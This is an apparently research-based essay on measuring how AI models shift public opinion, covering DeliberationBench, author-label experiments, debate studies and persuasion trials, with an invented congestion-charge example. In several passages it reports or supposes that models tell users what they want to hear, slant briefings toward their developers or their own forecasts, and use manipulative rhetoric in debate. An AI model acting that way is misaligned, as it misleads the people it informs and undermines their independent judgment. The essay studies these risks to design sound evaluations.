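A p-value doesn't measure the strength of an association, so a small one is compatible with a fairly loose resemblance. For example, a correlation of about 0.42 across 30 unrelated questions gives p = 0.02 but leaves more than 80% of the variation unexplained. This example doesn't estimate the correlation in DeliberationBench, where proposals within a topic are related. On the other hand, Hewitt and colleagues point out that chance error in both sets of shifts makes the measured association weaker than the true one.

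Even if the correlation were perfect, the model could still have a lot of influence. In this invented example, residents start with the same level of support in both processes.

| Proposal | Shift in the poll | Shift after talking with the model | Model's influence relative to the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | +2 | +12 | +10 |
| More bus lanes | +6 | +20 | +14 |
| Fewer parking spaces | −4 | 0 | +4 |

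The model's shift is always eight points more than twice the poll's shift, so the correlation between them is exactly 1. But the model raises support for all three proposals relative to the poll, and the poll's participants turned against fewer parking spaces while the model's users did not. The correlation doesn't show this, so researchers also need the differences between the shifts.

There is another reason DeliberationBench doesn't give a clean value of M − H. It randomized whether participants discussed policy or travel, but not whether they talked with a model or deliberated. The deliberation took place in polls held years earlier with different participants. The experiment therefore shows that conversations with ordinary models change opinions on these proposals, in broadly the same direction as deliberation does.

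The experiment doesn't test prediction. It has versions of M and H but no P, because nobody asked the models to predict anything. A model might shift opinion much as a poll does because it repeats arguments also found in the poll's briefing materials, yet be unable to predict where opinion would end up. Another model might forecast the poll well and still give its users a slanted account. A researcher could add P by asking each model to predict both shifts before the experiment begins, ideally for polls whose results it can't recall.

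#### The spread of opinion

Opinions became slightly more spread out after conversations with models, whereas the polls had brought them closer together. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, rose by 0.11 on the US policy questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions. The rise was statistically significant on its own (p < 0.01), but not when compared with the travel group (p = 0.07).

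The fall in spread in the polls should also be compared with a control group. Goyal and colleagues analysed the international version of the 2023 forum that supplied the chatbot questions. On the median question, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) fell by 9.3% among people who deliberated and by 5.8% among people who only took the two surveys, so much of the narrowing may have come from answering the questions twice. In the 2022 forum, which is not part of DeliberationBench, the variance fell less among people who deliberated (4.0%) than among those who did not (6.8%). If researchers subtracted the change in control groups from the change in the polls too, the reduction in spread would probably look smaller.

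The average Democrat and the average Republican moved 0.31 points closer together in the polls (p = 0.02), while conversations with models left the gap between them about the same (+0.03, p = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that people move towards the other side mainly when they meet its members.

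A city interested only in average ratings could ignore these differences. But the percentage of people who support a policy depends on the whole distribution of ratings, so a different spread can change that percentage even if the average stays the same.

#### When the poll is the worse guide

A result that differs from the poll's may be an improvement. Hewitt and colleagues note that a model might give people relevant information that the poll did not, and that this could move them in the opposite direction. It would be a mistake to penalise the model for that. Suppose a poll on road pricing took place before a neighbouring city dropped its charge. A model that tells residents about the city's decision may lower support below the poll's result, and residents would have good reason to prefer the model's account.

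The researchers therefore recommend investigating large differences one by one. They would be especially concerned about a difference that benefits the company behind the model. This concern applies to DeliberationBench because more than half of its proposals are about chatbots. One is about whether a chatbot should use past conversations to improve the user's experience even if the user doesn't know. A few proposals on which models favoured their developers could easily go unnoticed in an overall association.

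In a later essay, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, the same three researchers, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, give further reasons for caution. They write that a correlation of one is not the goal, although they would worry about a correlation of zero or below. A model might move people in the same direction as a poll by giving faulty or one-sided arguments. A different random sample of poll participants might also have changed their views differently, which would make H itself uncertain.

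Kroner Dale and colleagues also plan to test new models on simulated users and run an experiment with people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. This would be much cheaper, but the personas in Wali and Tayyab's tests matched real participants poorly, so the simulation would first need careful checking against human data. If it missed a harmful influence, the researchers would not run the experiment that could reveal it.

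### What does a finding of no difference show?

If support reaches 50% in both of the city's arms, the model's briefing may have no influence of its own, but the same result can arise in other ways.

The librarians may have used a model. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) suggests how much of their text could then come from the model. In its main study, 1,501 UK adults gave opinions on political propositions, and a model wrote a paragraph for them from their rating, their bullet points or their own paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. The editing rate was below 30% for every type of input, even when people gave only a rating and the model had to choose all the reasons.

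If the model wrote a share c of the supposedly human-written briefings, and these affect readers just as the model's own briefings do, the measured difference shrinks to (1 − c) times the true one. If c is 40%, an influence of 11 points is measured as 6.6. This was probably a minor problem for Bai and colleagues, who ran their experiments when few people had used a chatbot, but anyone repeating their work now would have to deal with it. A researcher can supervise the writers, deny them access to a model and give them only sources written by people, which is more reliable than having them promise not to use a model.

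Both briefings may also omit the same consideration. If neither the model nor the librarians mention the neighbouring city that dropped its charge, the omission affects both arms equally and M − H is zero. *Can LLMs deliberate?* suggests that models may tend to leave out perspectives. Groups of simulated deliberators scored 6.5 on its measure of perspective diversity, compared with 18.8 for human groups. These were discussions rather than briefings, and a single librarian might not do much better than a model. The researcher could ask shopkeepers, commuters and night-shift workers what a briefing should mention, then check both texts against the combined list to find shared omissions. Adding an arm with a briefing that covers the whole list would show whether the omissions matter.

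Small samples are the most common reason for missing a difference. With 300 residents in each arm and support near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points. If the model's true influence were five points, the experiment would detect a significant difference less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require almost 1,600 residents per arm.

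Bai and colleagues measured their outcome more precisely, but their study also found small effects. On the smoking ban, the interval for the difference between model and human runs from −1.60 to 2.12 points. Since the human-written messages moved support by 3.36 points, the model could plausibly have been anywhere from about half as persuasive as the lay writers to about 60% more persuasive. To conclude that two briefings are equivalent, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then rule out a difference that large.

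Finally, the librarians have biases too. If both they and the model's training text favour public transport, both briefings will raise support for the charge by similar amounts. A researcher can partly check for this by commissioning briefings from several human teams. Suppose support for the charge is 44%, 48%, 50%, 53% and 55% among readers of five teams' briefings, and 61% among readers of the model's. The human average is 50%, so the model's influence is 11 points, and its result is outside the human range. If the five teams' results had instead been 38%, 44%, 50%, 55% and 63%, the average and the model's influence would be the same, but two of the teams would be further from the average than the model.

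With only five human teams, the model's briefing would produce the highest support of the six one time in six, even if it were no different in kind from the human ones. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take 19 teams. The teams should also come from different backgrounds, because librarians who share an employer and read the same local newspaper may agree closely and still give residents a one-sided account.

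## Does it help to hide who wrote the briefing, or what was predicted?

When the city compares the model's briefing with the librarians', residents may respond to the author as well as the text. Someone who distrusts AI might discount the model's page on the congestion charge, and someone who distrusts the council might discount the librarians' page. Reader blinding prevents this by hiding who or what wrote the briefing. Writer blinding hides the prediction from whoever writes the briefing, so the writer can't steer residents towards it. A city can use either kind of blinding without the other.

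### Separating the text from its label

Drug researchers have a similar problem, because people who drink alcohol respond partly to the alcohol and partly to what they expect it to do. The balanced placebo design separates the two. Researchers tell half the participants that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are getting a placebo, but within each half, some get the drug and the rest get the placebo. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (2011) explains that people who take the drug but believe it is a placebo show the drug's effect without the expectation. The effect of expectation alone appears in people who take a placebo but believe it is the drug. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* (2007) notes that researchers have mostly used the design to study alcohol and caffeine.

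To apply this to briefings, the researcher varies the actual author and the stated author independently. The table gives invented percentages of residents who support the charge.

| | Stated author: librarians | Stated author: model |
|---|---|---|
| Librarians wrote it | 50 | 47 |
| Model wrote it | 61 | 57 |

Comparing the two texts under the same label isolates the effect of the content. The model's text raises support by 11 points when both carry the librarians' name and by 10 when both carry the model's. Putting the model's name on the same text instead of the librarians' lowers support by 3 or 4 points, which is the effect of trust in the source.

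If the city used only honest labels, it would compare 50% with 57% and report an influence of seven points. The city should expect that difference if it publishes each briefing under its true author's name, but seven points understates the effect of the text because some residents distrust the model. If residents trusted the model more than the librarians, honest labels would overstate the effect instead.

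### The same text under different labels

A simpler design gives everyone the same text and varies only the stated author, like the placebo studies in which everyone takes a placebo and half believe it is a drug. This measures trust in the source but can't show how one author's text differs from another's.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, used this design with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message supporting one of four policies, on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, GPT-4o wrote one message for each policy, and the researchers edited the text only to correct factual errors. A random third of participants read that an expert AI model had generated the message, a third read that a human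 policy expert had written it, and a third read nothing about its author.

Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the label had no significant effect on how much their support changed. Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.04 points less than messages with the human label, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points.

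In this setting, the influence came mainly from the content, and hiding the author from readers would not have removed it. Even at the edge of the interval, the choice between the AI and human labels accounts for less than a third of the average shift. The study had no group that read nothing, so some of the 9.74 points may come from answering the same question twice, but this would not affect the comparison between labels.

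The label could still have a small effect. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who doubted their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063), and among older participants it was 3.13 points and significant. The study also used policies that few people discuss or hold firm views on, and both labels described the author as an expert, so a plain "written by AI" label on a briefing about a charge that residents already argue over might have a different effect.

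### An experiment that varied both authors

Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, ran the full two-by-two design for the International Food Policy Research Institute. They chose ten academic papers on food systems that each had a blog post by a researcher, and had ChatGPT write another post from each paper. The two versions were similar in length and had the same figures and format. The readers were 366 people in eleven countries, most with at least a master's degree. The study randomised which version each person read and which author it was attributed to.

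These percentages, calculated from the paper's regression estimates, are the shares of readers who rated the post's overall quality high or very high. They measure readers' opinions of the post, not whether readers endorsed a policy.

| | Stated author: researchers | Stated author: researchers using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers wrote it | 70 | 60 |
| ChatGPT wrote it | 54 | 65 |

ChatGPT's posts did 16 points worse than the human-written ones when the researchers were named as authors, but about five points better with the AI statement. If a study had used only one of these labels, its conclusion about the text would have depended on which one. Averaged over both labels, ChatGPT's text did about six points worse, which describes neither result well.

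Keenan and colleagues conclude that readers penalise ambiguity about the author. Readers may also have noticed when a text didn't fit its label, since both accurate combinations did better than both false ones. Neither explanation is secure, because each group had only about 90 readers, and the reversal between the columns is barely significant here and not significant for the average quality score. The AI statement was also rather mild, because it added that the researchers had reviewed the text and took full responsibility for it. The paper's list of which group saw which statement contradicts its account of the design, probably because of a mistake in naming the groups.

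The groups did not differ significantly in their stated plans to share the post or use it in decisions. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political text don't necessarily reflect how much it persuades them. A city should therefore use this design with its own survey question instead of asking residents to rate the briefing.

### When beliefs about the source matter

Two similar experiments on conversations reached different results. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Some participants thought they were talking with an AI and others with an "expert", but the label made no significant difference.

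Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, studied Covid-19 conspiracy theories among people with negative attitudes to the vaccine. To make it believable when they labelled the AI as human, they added typing delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran sessions only during office hours. Compared with a control group that chatted about the fire department, participants who knew they were talking with an AI lost 7.9 points of confidence in their theory, and those who thought they were talking with a person lost 13.8, so the label accounted for 5.9 points.

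Some of this difference may arise because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in the human-label group. Nobody in the AI-label group could fail that check. Including the 87 would reduce the difference between the labels to roughly two points if they had not changed their minds at all, or to about four if they had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did.

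Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, or that people have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026) reports research in which an AI label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. But *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis of 121 experiments across subjects, in which AI and human communicators didn't differ in their effect on attitudes.

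Labels seem to matter more when they tell people something about the evidence. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph stops being evidence once people know it was fabricated, but a correct figure for bus speeds is just as good whether a model or a librarian supplied it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

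People's beliefs about an author's motives can matter a good deal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy.

| What participants saw | Shift in support, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 |

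With an equivalence test, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ruled out an effect of the plain label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, changed only what participants believed about the model's politics. They had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale when participants saw no warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when they first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party.

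Hiding whether a person or a model wrote the briefing is probably less important than hiding who wanted it written. If only one briefing carries the logo of the council that proposed the charge, the city can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of motive. Both briefings should come with the same statement about who commissioned them and why.

### Readers guess

Readers still wonder who wrote a text when the author's name is left off. In the unlabelled group of Gallegos and colleagues' study, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. That is tolerable blinding for a two-page text, but blinding is close to impossible in a live chat. In every group of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, between 98% and 99% of participants knew they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

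The researcher should therefore ask residents who they think wrote their briefing, but only after they have answered the question about the charge. If the mix of guesses is the same in both arms, a difference in endorsement is unlikely to come from beliefs about the author. It's safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and report the guesses separately. Dropping the residents who guessed correctly can undo the random assignment, because people who dislike a briefing may be quicker to suspect a machine.

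A label can also affect who finishes a study. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 47.5% of people in the "expert" group dropped out, compared with 42.7% in the AI group. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that those who left had not changed their minds, and still found no effect of the label.

### Hiding the prediction from the writer

A librarian who knows that the model predicted 62% might give cleaner air an extra paragraph because it now seems to be what residents care about. She might cut an objection that apparently won't persuade anyone. Or she might try to prove the model wrong. She could do any of this without noticing, like the teachers who expected certain pupils to improve.

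When people write the briefing, sealing the prediction is enough, as long as the editors and fact-checkers who can change the text can't see it either.

A model that made the prediction is much harder to blind. Opening a new session removes the earlier conversation from the model's input, but it doesn't change the weights, the numbers fixed during training that determine how the model responds. If the researcher describes the charge and the residents again, the same weights will tend to produce the same forecast. The researcher can check how much a new session hides by asking for the prediction in a hundred new sessions. If the answers fall between 59% and 65%, sealing the original prediction of 62% did not usefully hide it, because the model can produce roughly the same figure again.

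A new session still helps somewhat, because the model can't refer back to the exact number it predicted or the reasoning behind it. But it doesn't remove a slant that affects both the forecast and the briefing.

The software should at least deny the writing model access to the sealed file. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took a similar precaution for a different purpose. Their chatbot's server never received the label a participant had seen, so the chatbot couldn't adapt its arguments to it.

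### Can a different model write the briefing?

A second model has different weights, so it can't simply regenerate the first model's forecast. But it has probably learned from much of the same text, and its briefing may influence residents similarly.

The best evidence on this comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who had people discuss policy with six models. They tested whether the models' effects on opinion differed in each of the 12 topics, and describe the results as strikingly similar. Only one topic, US emissions targets, showed a significant difference (p = 0.01), which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. At least one of 12 independent tests would give a result that strong by chance about 11% of the time. Participants did notice differences between the models. They rated DeepSeek V3.1 as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 considerably lower on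 most measures.

This doesn't show that the models have the same influence. With six models and 12 topics, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the ten-point scale, the margin of error for the difference between two models would be about 0.6 points. An equivalence test like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's would show how large a difference the data can exclude. Still, these results give some reason to expect that changing models won't remove much of the influence.

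Suppose support for the charge is 59% after the second model's briefing and 61% after the first model's. If a researcher used the second model's briefing as the reference process, they would report a foresight error of three points for the prediction of 62% and an influence of two points for the first model. Using the librarians' briefing, which gives 50%, the foresight error is 12 points and the influence is 11. The two models share nine points of influence relative to the librarians, which the researcher would have counted as foresight.

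The second model is more useful as an additional arm than as a replacement for the librarians. Comparing the two models' readers then shows how much of the influence is specific to the predicting model, and comparing both groups with the librarians' readers shows how much influence the models share.

### Giving the writer a random target

To test whether a known prediction affects a briefing, a researcher can give the writer a randomly chosen figure, present it as a forecast of support after reflection, and ask for a balanced briefing. If residents' endorsement rises and falls with the figure, the figure influenced what the writer wrote. This resembles the experiments with altered film and joke ratings, except that only the writer sees the false figure.

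For example, the model writes 20 briefings after seeing a forecast of 35% and another 20 after seeing one of 75%. Each briefing goes to 50 residents, who never learn the forecast. If support is 53% among readers of the first set and 61% among readers of the second, the 40-point difference in the forecast has raised support by eight points, or 0.2 points for each point of difference.

The test needs many briefings because the lottery assigns targets to briefings, not to residents. Suppose support varies with a standard deviation of four points across briefings written from identical instructions. With 20 briefings for each target, the standard error of the eight-point difference is about 2.6 points. With only one briefing for each target and the same 2,000 residents, it is about 6.1 points, and the researcher couldn't tell an effect of the target from an ordinary difference between two texts.

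If endorsement follows the target, the city should not let writers see predictions. But a result of zero doesn't show that the model isn't steering residents towards its own forecast, because the test only measures the effect of a supplied one. A model might disregard a supplied figure of 35% as implausible and still write a briefing that leads residents to its own forecast of 62%. The test can also wrongly implicate a model that follows the supplied forecast as a hint about what the user wants, but would never push residents towards a forecast of its own. The researcher should use plausible targets and include briefings written with no target.

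Using two predicting models comes closer to testing the effect of a model's own expectation. Suppose model A predicts more support than model B for the congestion charge, but less for new bus lanes. Both write briefings on both questions, and each resident reads one at random. If A's readers support the charge more than B's readers do, and the bus lanes less, each model's briefings seem to follow its predictions. A general slant in favour of green policies couldn't explain this pattern. The researcher would need many such questions, and models that disagree often enough. Even then, the prediction may not have caused the briefing's slant, since both could come from the same training text. This matters little to the city, because the briefing makes the prediction come true either way.

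### Deception and debriefing

The two-by-two design requires lying to half the participants about who wrote their briefing. *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (2005) treats the balanced placebo design as the clearest example of the conflict between studying expectations and being honest with participants.

Researchers usually deal with the deception by telling participants the truth afterwards (debriefing). Gallegos and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues both disclosed the real author at the end of the study. Ballot and colleagues also recruited only people who had agreed to take part in deceptive studies, instructed the chatbot to admit that it was an AI if anyone asked, and let participants withdraw their data after the debriefing. Withdrawals can bias the comparison if people who feel cheated remove their answers, so the researcher should report how many people withdrew from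 each arm.

If residents learn the truth as soon as they finish, they may tell neighbours who haven't taken the survey yet. The researcher can prevent this by debriefing everyone on the day the survey closes. If the city also wants to measure opinions a month later, waiting until then to debrief residents is harder to justify, especially if they will vote on the charge in the meantime. The debriefing should name the real author and include the other briefing, because a resident who learns only that a model wrote her briefing still hasn't seen what the librarians would have told her.

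If participants talk to a chatbot, the law may also limit what a researcher can hide. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system.

The city can avoid most of the deception by withholding the author's name instead of giving a false one. It can tell all residents that a librarian or an AI system wrote their briefing, and that they will find out which when the survey closes. The city then can't estimate how much residents trust each source, but it can still compare the two texts, which helps show whether the model's briefing produced the result the model had predicted. Avoiding deception also matters if the council will need residents' trust at its next consultation.

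## What do briefings written by opposing sides add?

The city could also ask people who openly disagree about the congestion charge to write the briefings, instead of looking for an even-handed writer. Residents would then read a case for the charge, a case against it, or both. Each briefing would be slanted, but the city could measure how much the slant matters, and each writer would have a strong reason to look for what the other left out.

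### How the sides write and check their cases

Suppose an air-quality campaign supports the charge and the chamber of commerce opposes it.

1. Each side writes its strongest case in two pages, without seeing the other's.
2. The sides exchange texts, and each may write a half-page rebuttal.
3. Each side may challenge factual errors in the other's text. An arbiter whom both accepted beforehand decides whether the writer must correct them.
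4. The researcher randomly assigns residents to read the case for, the case against, or both. For residents who read both, a lottery decides which comes first.

An opponent can catch omissions that a fact-checker would miss. The chamber of commerce, for example, would probably open with the neighbouring city that dropped its charge.

The right to challenge errors matters because readers don't seem to notice them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants chatted with a person or a model that argued for a policy. The share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Writers who try only to win may also become less careful with facts, since the methods that made models more persuasive in earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also made them less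 accurate.

Only residents who read both cases should see the rebuttals, because a resident who read only the campaign's case would learn from its rebuttal what the chamber argued. The researcher can measure what rebuttals add by giving them to a random half of the residents who read both cases. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly compares full AI debates with a version that stops after the critic's opening.

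Scientists who disagree sometimes use a related arrangement called adversarial collaboration. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes a version in which both sides agree on empirical tests and run them with an arbiter. Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about the conjunction effect. After reading a description of a woman named Linda, many people judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, although the combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. Hertwig claimed that the effect disappears when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, and that some participants had misread the word "and". He proposed clearer wordings, and Kahneman disagreed with his predictions. An *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already used a similar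 method with Edwin Locke.

The campaign and the chamber could likewise agree on the test first, including the survey question, the page limit and the arbiter. Each would also seal a prediction of what residents will say after reading both cases. The city could then compare the model's forecast with those of people who know the local argument well.

Even when opponents agree on a test, its result may not generalise. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) reports a close replication of the 2001 study with 1,032 people, which tested the effect for two characters, Linda and James. The entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed, because the effect appeared for Linda but not for James. A city should likewise test a model on several questions,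 not just the charge.

Deliberative polls use opponents as reviewers instead of authors. A committee of stakeholders with different views reads the draft materials and objects to whatever seems wrong or unfair, and the organisers then revise the drafts. This produces a single text that the sides can accept, which is useful for a reference process. But the organisers can't tell from a single text how far opinion would have moved if residents had heard only one side.

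### The range across briefings

Let F be the percentage who endorse a policy after reading the case for it, and A the percentage who endorse it after reading the case against it. The range across briefings is F − A. The table gives invented results for two questions.

| Question | After the case for (F) | After the case against (A) | After both | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 70 | 35 | 52 | 35 |
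| New bus station | 54 | 50 | 52 | 4 |

A prediction of 52% is exactly right on both questions for residents who read both cases. On the charge, it is 18 points too low for residents who read only the case for it and 17 points too high for those who read only the case against. On the bus station, it is within two points whichever briefing residents read.

A better forecaster couldn't avoid this with a single number. For any prediction P between A and F, the two errors add up to the range:

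(F − P) + (P − A) = F − A

At least one of the errors must therefore be at least half the range, and half the range is 17.5 points for the charge and 2 points for the bus station. A single prediction of what residents would support "on reflection" is fairly well defined for the bus station even if nobody specifies what they will read, but a prediction for the charge means little without that detail.

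The range also gives a scale for measuring the model's influence. In the earlier example, 50% of residents supported the charge after reading the librarians' briefing and 61% after reading the model's. The librarians' briefing therefore put support 43% of the way from A to F, while the model's supposedly balanced briefing put it 74% of the way to F, the level that open campaigners produced. The same 11-point influence would be more alarming for the bus station, because it is nearly three times the range that the two sides' advocates produced on that question.

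A narrow range doesn't prove that residents hold firm views, since two badly written cases would also produce one. A narrow range is also hard to establish statistically. With 300 readers in each arm, a measured range of 4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −4 to 12. Estimating the range to within three points would take about 2,100 readers per arm.

The range probably depends on whether residents know that a campaigner wrote their briefing. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed a chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions, it shifted support only about half as far as it did without disclosure. The estimated reduction was at least two points on each of the 60 issues. The city should therefore apply the same disclosure rule to both sides and report it with the range.

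Reading order can also affect the result for residents who read both cases. Suppose support is 56% when the case for the charge comes last and 48% when it comes first. The average is 52%, but if the city posted the same leaflet to every household, support would be 48% or 56%, depending on which case came first.

### Do opposing arguments cancel out?

Political scientists have studied a version of this question using frames, which are descriptions of an issue that emphasise one consideration. Most early framing experiments showed each participant a single frame. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed some participants two opposing frames. For example, they presented a rally by an extremist group as a matter of free speech, public order, or both. Participants who saw one frame shifted their opinions towards it,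 while those who saw both were more likely to take the position that fitted their underlying values.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), also varied the strength of the frames, which other people had rated beforehand. Strong opposing frames roughly offset each other. But a strong frame influenced people more than a weak one even when they saw the weak one more often, and a weak frame sometimes pushed people towards the other side. So reading both cases would bring residents back towards the middle only if the two sides argue about equally well. If the chamber hires a professional writer and the campaign relies on a volunteer, residents who read both will probably end up closer to the chamber's position.

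Research on AI debate tests whether hearing opposing arguments helps people find the right answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is correct. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the early results as mixed. In 2022, short debates didn't improve judges' accuracy on questions about a text the judges couldn't fully read. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but gave no consistent benefit otherwise.

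Later studies used claims on which people already hold views, which is closer to the city's problem. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about Covid-19. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. In some sessions two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, and in others a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer. The first two rows below are calculated from the paper's session counts.

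| Who argued | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two debaters, one for each answer | 63% | 70% |

Accuracy with single advisers spanned a range of 47 points, with a midpoint of 61%. Accuracy after a debate was nine points above that midpoint, which suggests that the opposing arguments did not simply cancel and that people could often tell which side had the better evidence. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy was 15 points higher after debates than after sessions with a single adviser. Among sceptics, it was 4.7 points higher, which was not significant (p = 0.2).

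Carro and colleagues used less familiar subjects, ten scientific and technological developments on which about half the judges began with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate (p = 0.028), while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% in a separate group that consulted a single adviser. This is weaker evidence for debate over a single adviser than it looks, because the groups had only about 90 and 80 people and the debate group started lower, with more room to improve. The groups' final accuracy differed by nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight.

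In another condition, judges answered a related question that the debate hadn't covered, and 58.4% were correct, not significantly better than chance. Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The city also couldn't safely replace residents with language models in such a test. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

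There is no correct answer to whether residents should support a road charge, so if 52% support it after reading both cases, the researcher can't tell whether they weighed the arguments well or followed the livelier writing. Style has an effect even when there is a correct answer. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts towards the side that used it, even though the other side also argued its case.

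### Can a human opponent balance a model?

If a model argues for the charge and the chamber's staff argue against it, the two sides may not be equally persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader who argued for it. The researchers offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

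| Who argued | Shift compared with a non-political chat, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved on their earlier performance by about one point, which was not a significant change. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. In a fourth experiment, a model raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers.

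Each participant talked with one persuader at a time, so the experiments didn't test what happens when a model and a person argue against each other. If their effects simply added up, a model arguing for the charge would outweigh an elite debater arguing against it by about five points. Chong and Druckman's results suggest the gap could be larger, because a weak case can reduce support for its own side.

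The models' advantage seems to come mainly from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). A two-page limit for each side may therefore remove much of the imbalance, though a model could still fit more claims onto a page. A live chatbot arguing for only one side would probably bring the imbalance back.

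Much of the effect also fades. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. If the effects of partisan briefings fade similarly, a range of 35 points on the day of the survey could be much narrower by the time of a referendum.

Letting the chamber use a model too would reduce the difference in skill, but two cases drafted with the same model may share its omissions. The researchers also point out that the company behind a model can decide which positions it will argue for, so equal access doesn't guarantee an equal contest. A model may also argue better for the side it agrees with, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports from debates with a language model as the judge. If the city asked one model for both cases, the case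 the model already favoured might be stronger, and reading both wouldn't correct the slant.

### What two sides can leave out

Opponents expose each other's omissions only when one of them benefits from doing so. Suppose the city could tax workplace parking instead of charging drivers. The campaign leaves out the tax because it would compete with the charge, and the chamber leaves it out because its members own many of the car parks. All the residents then answer without having heard of the tax, and the range doesn't show that anything is missing.

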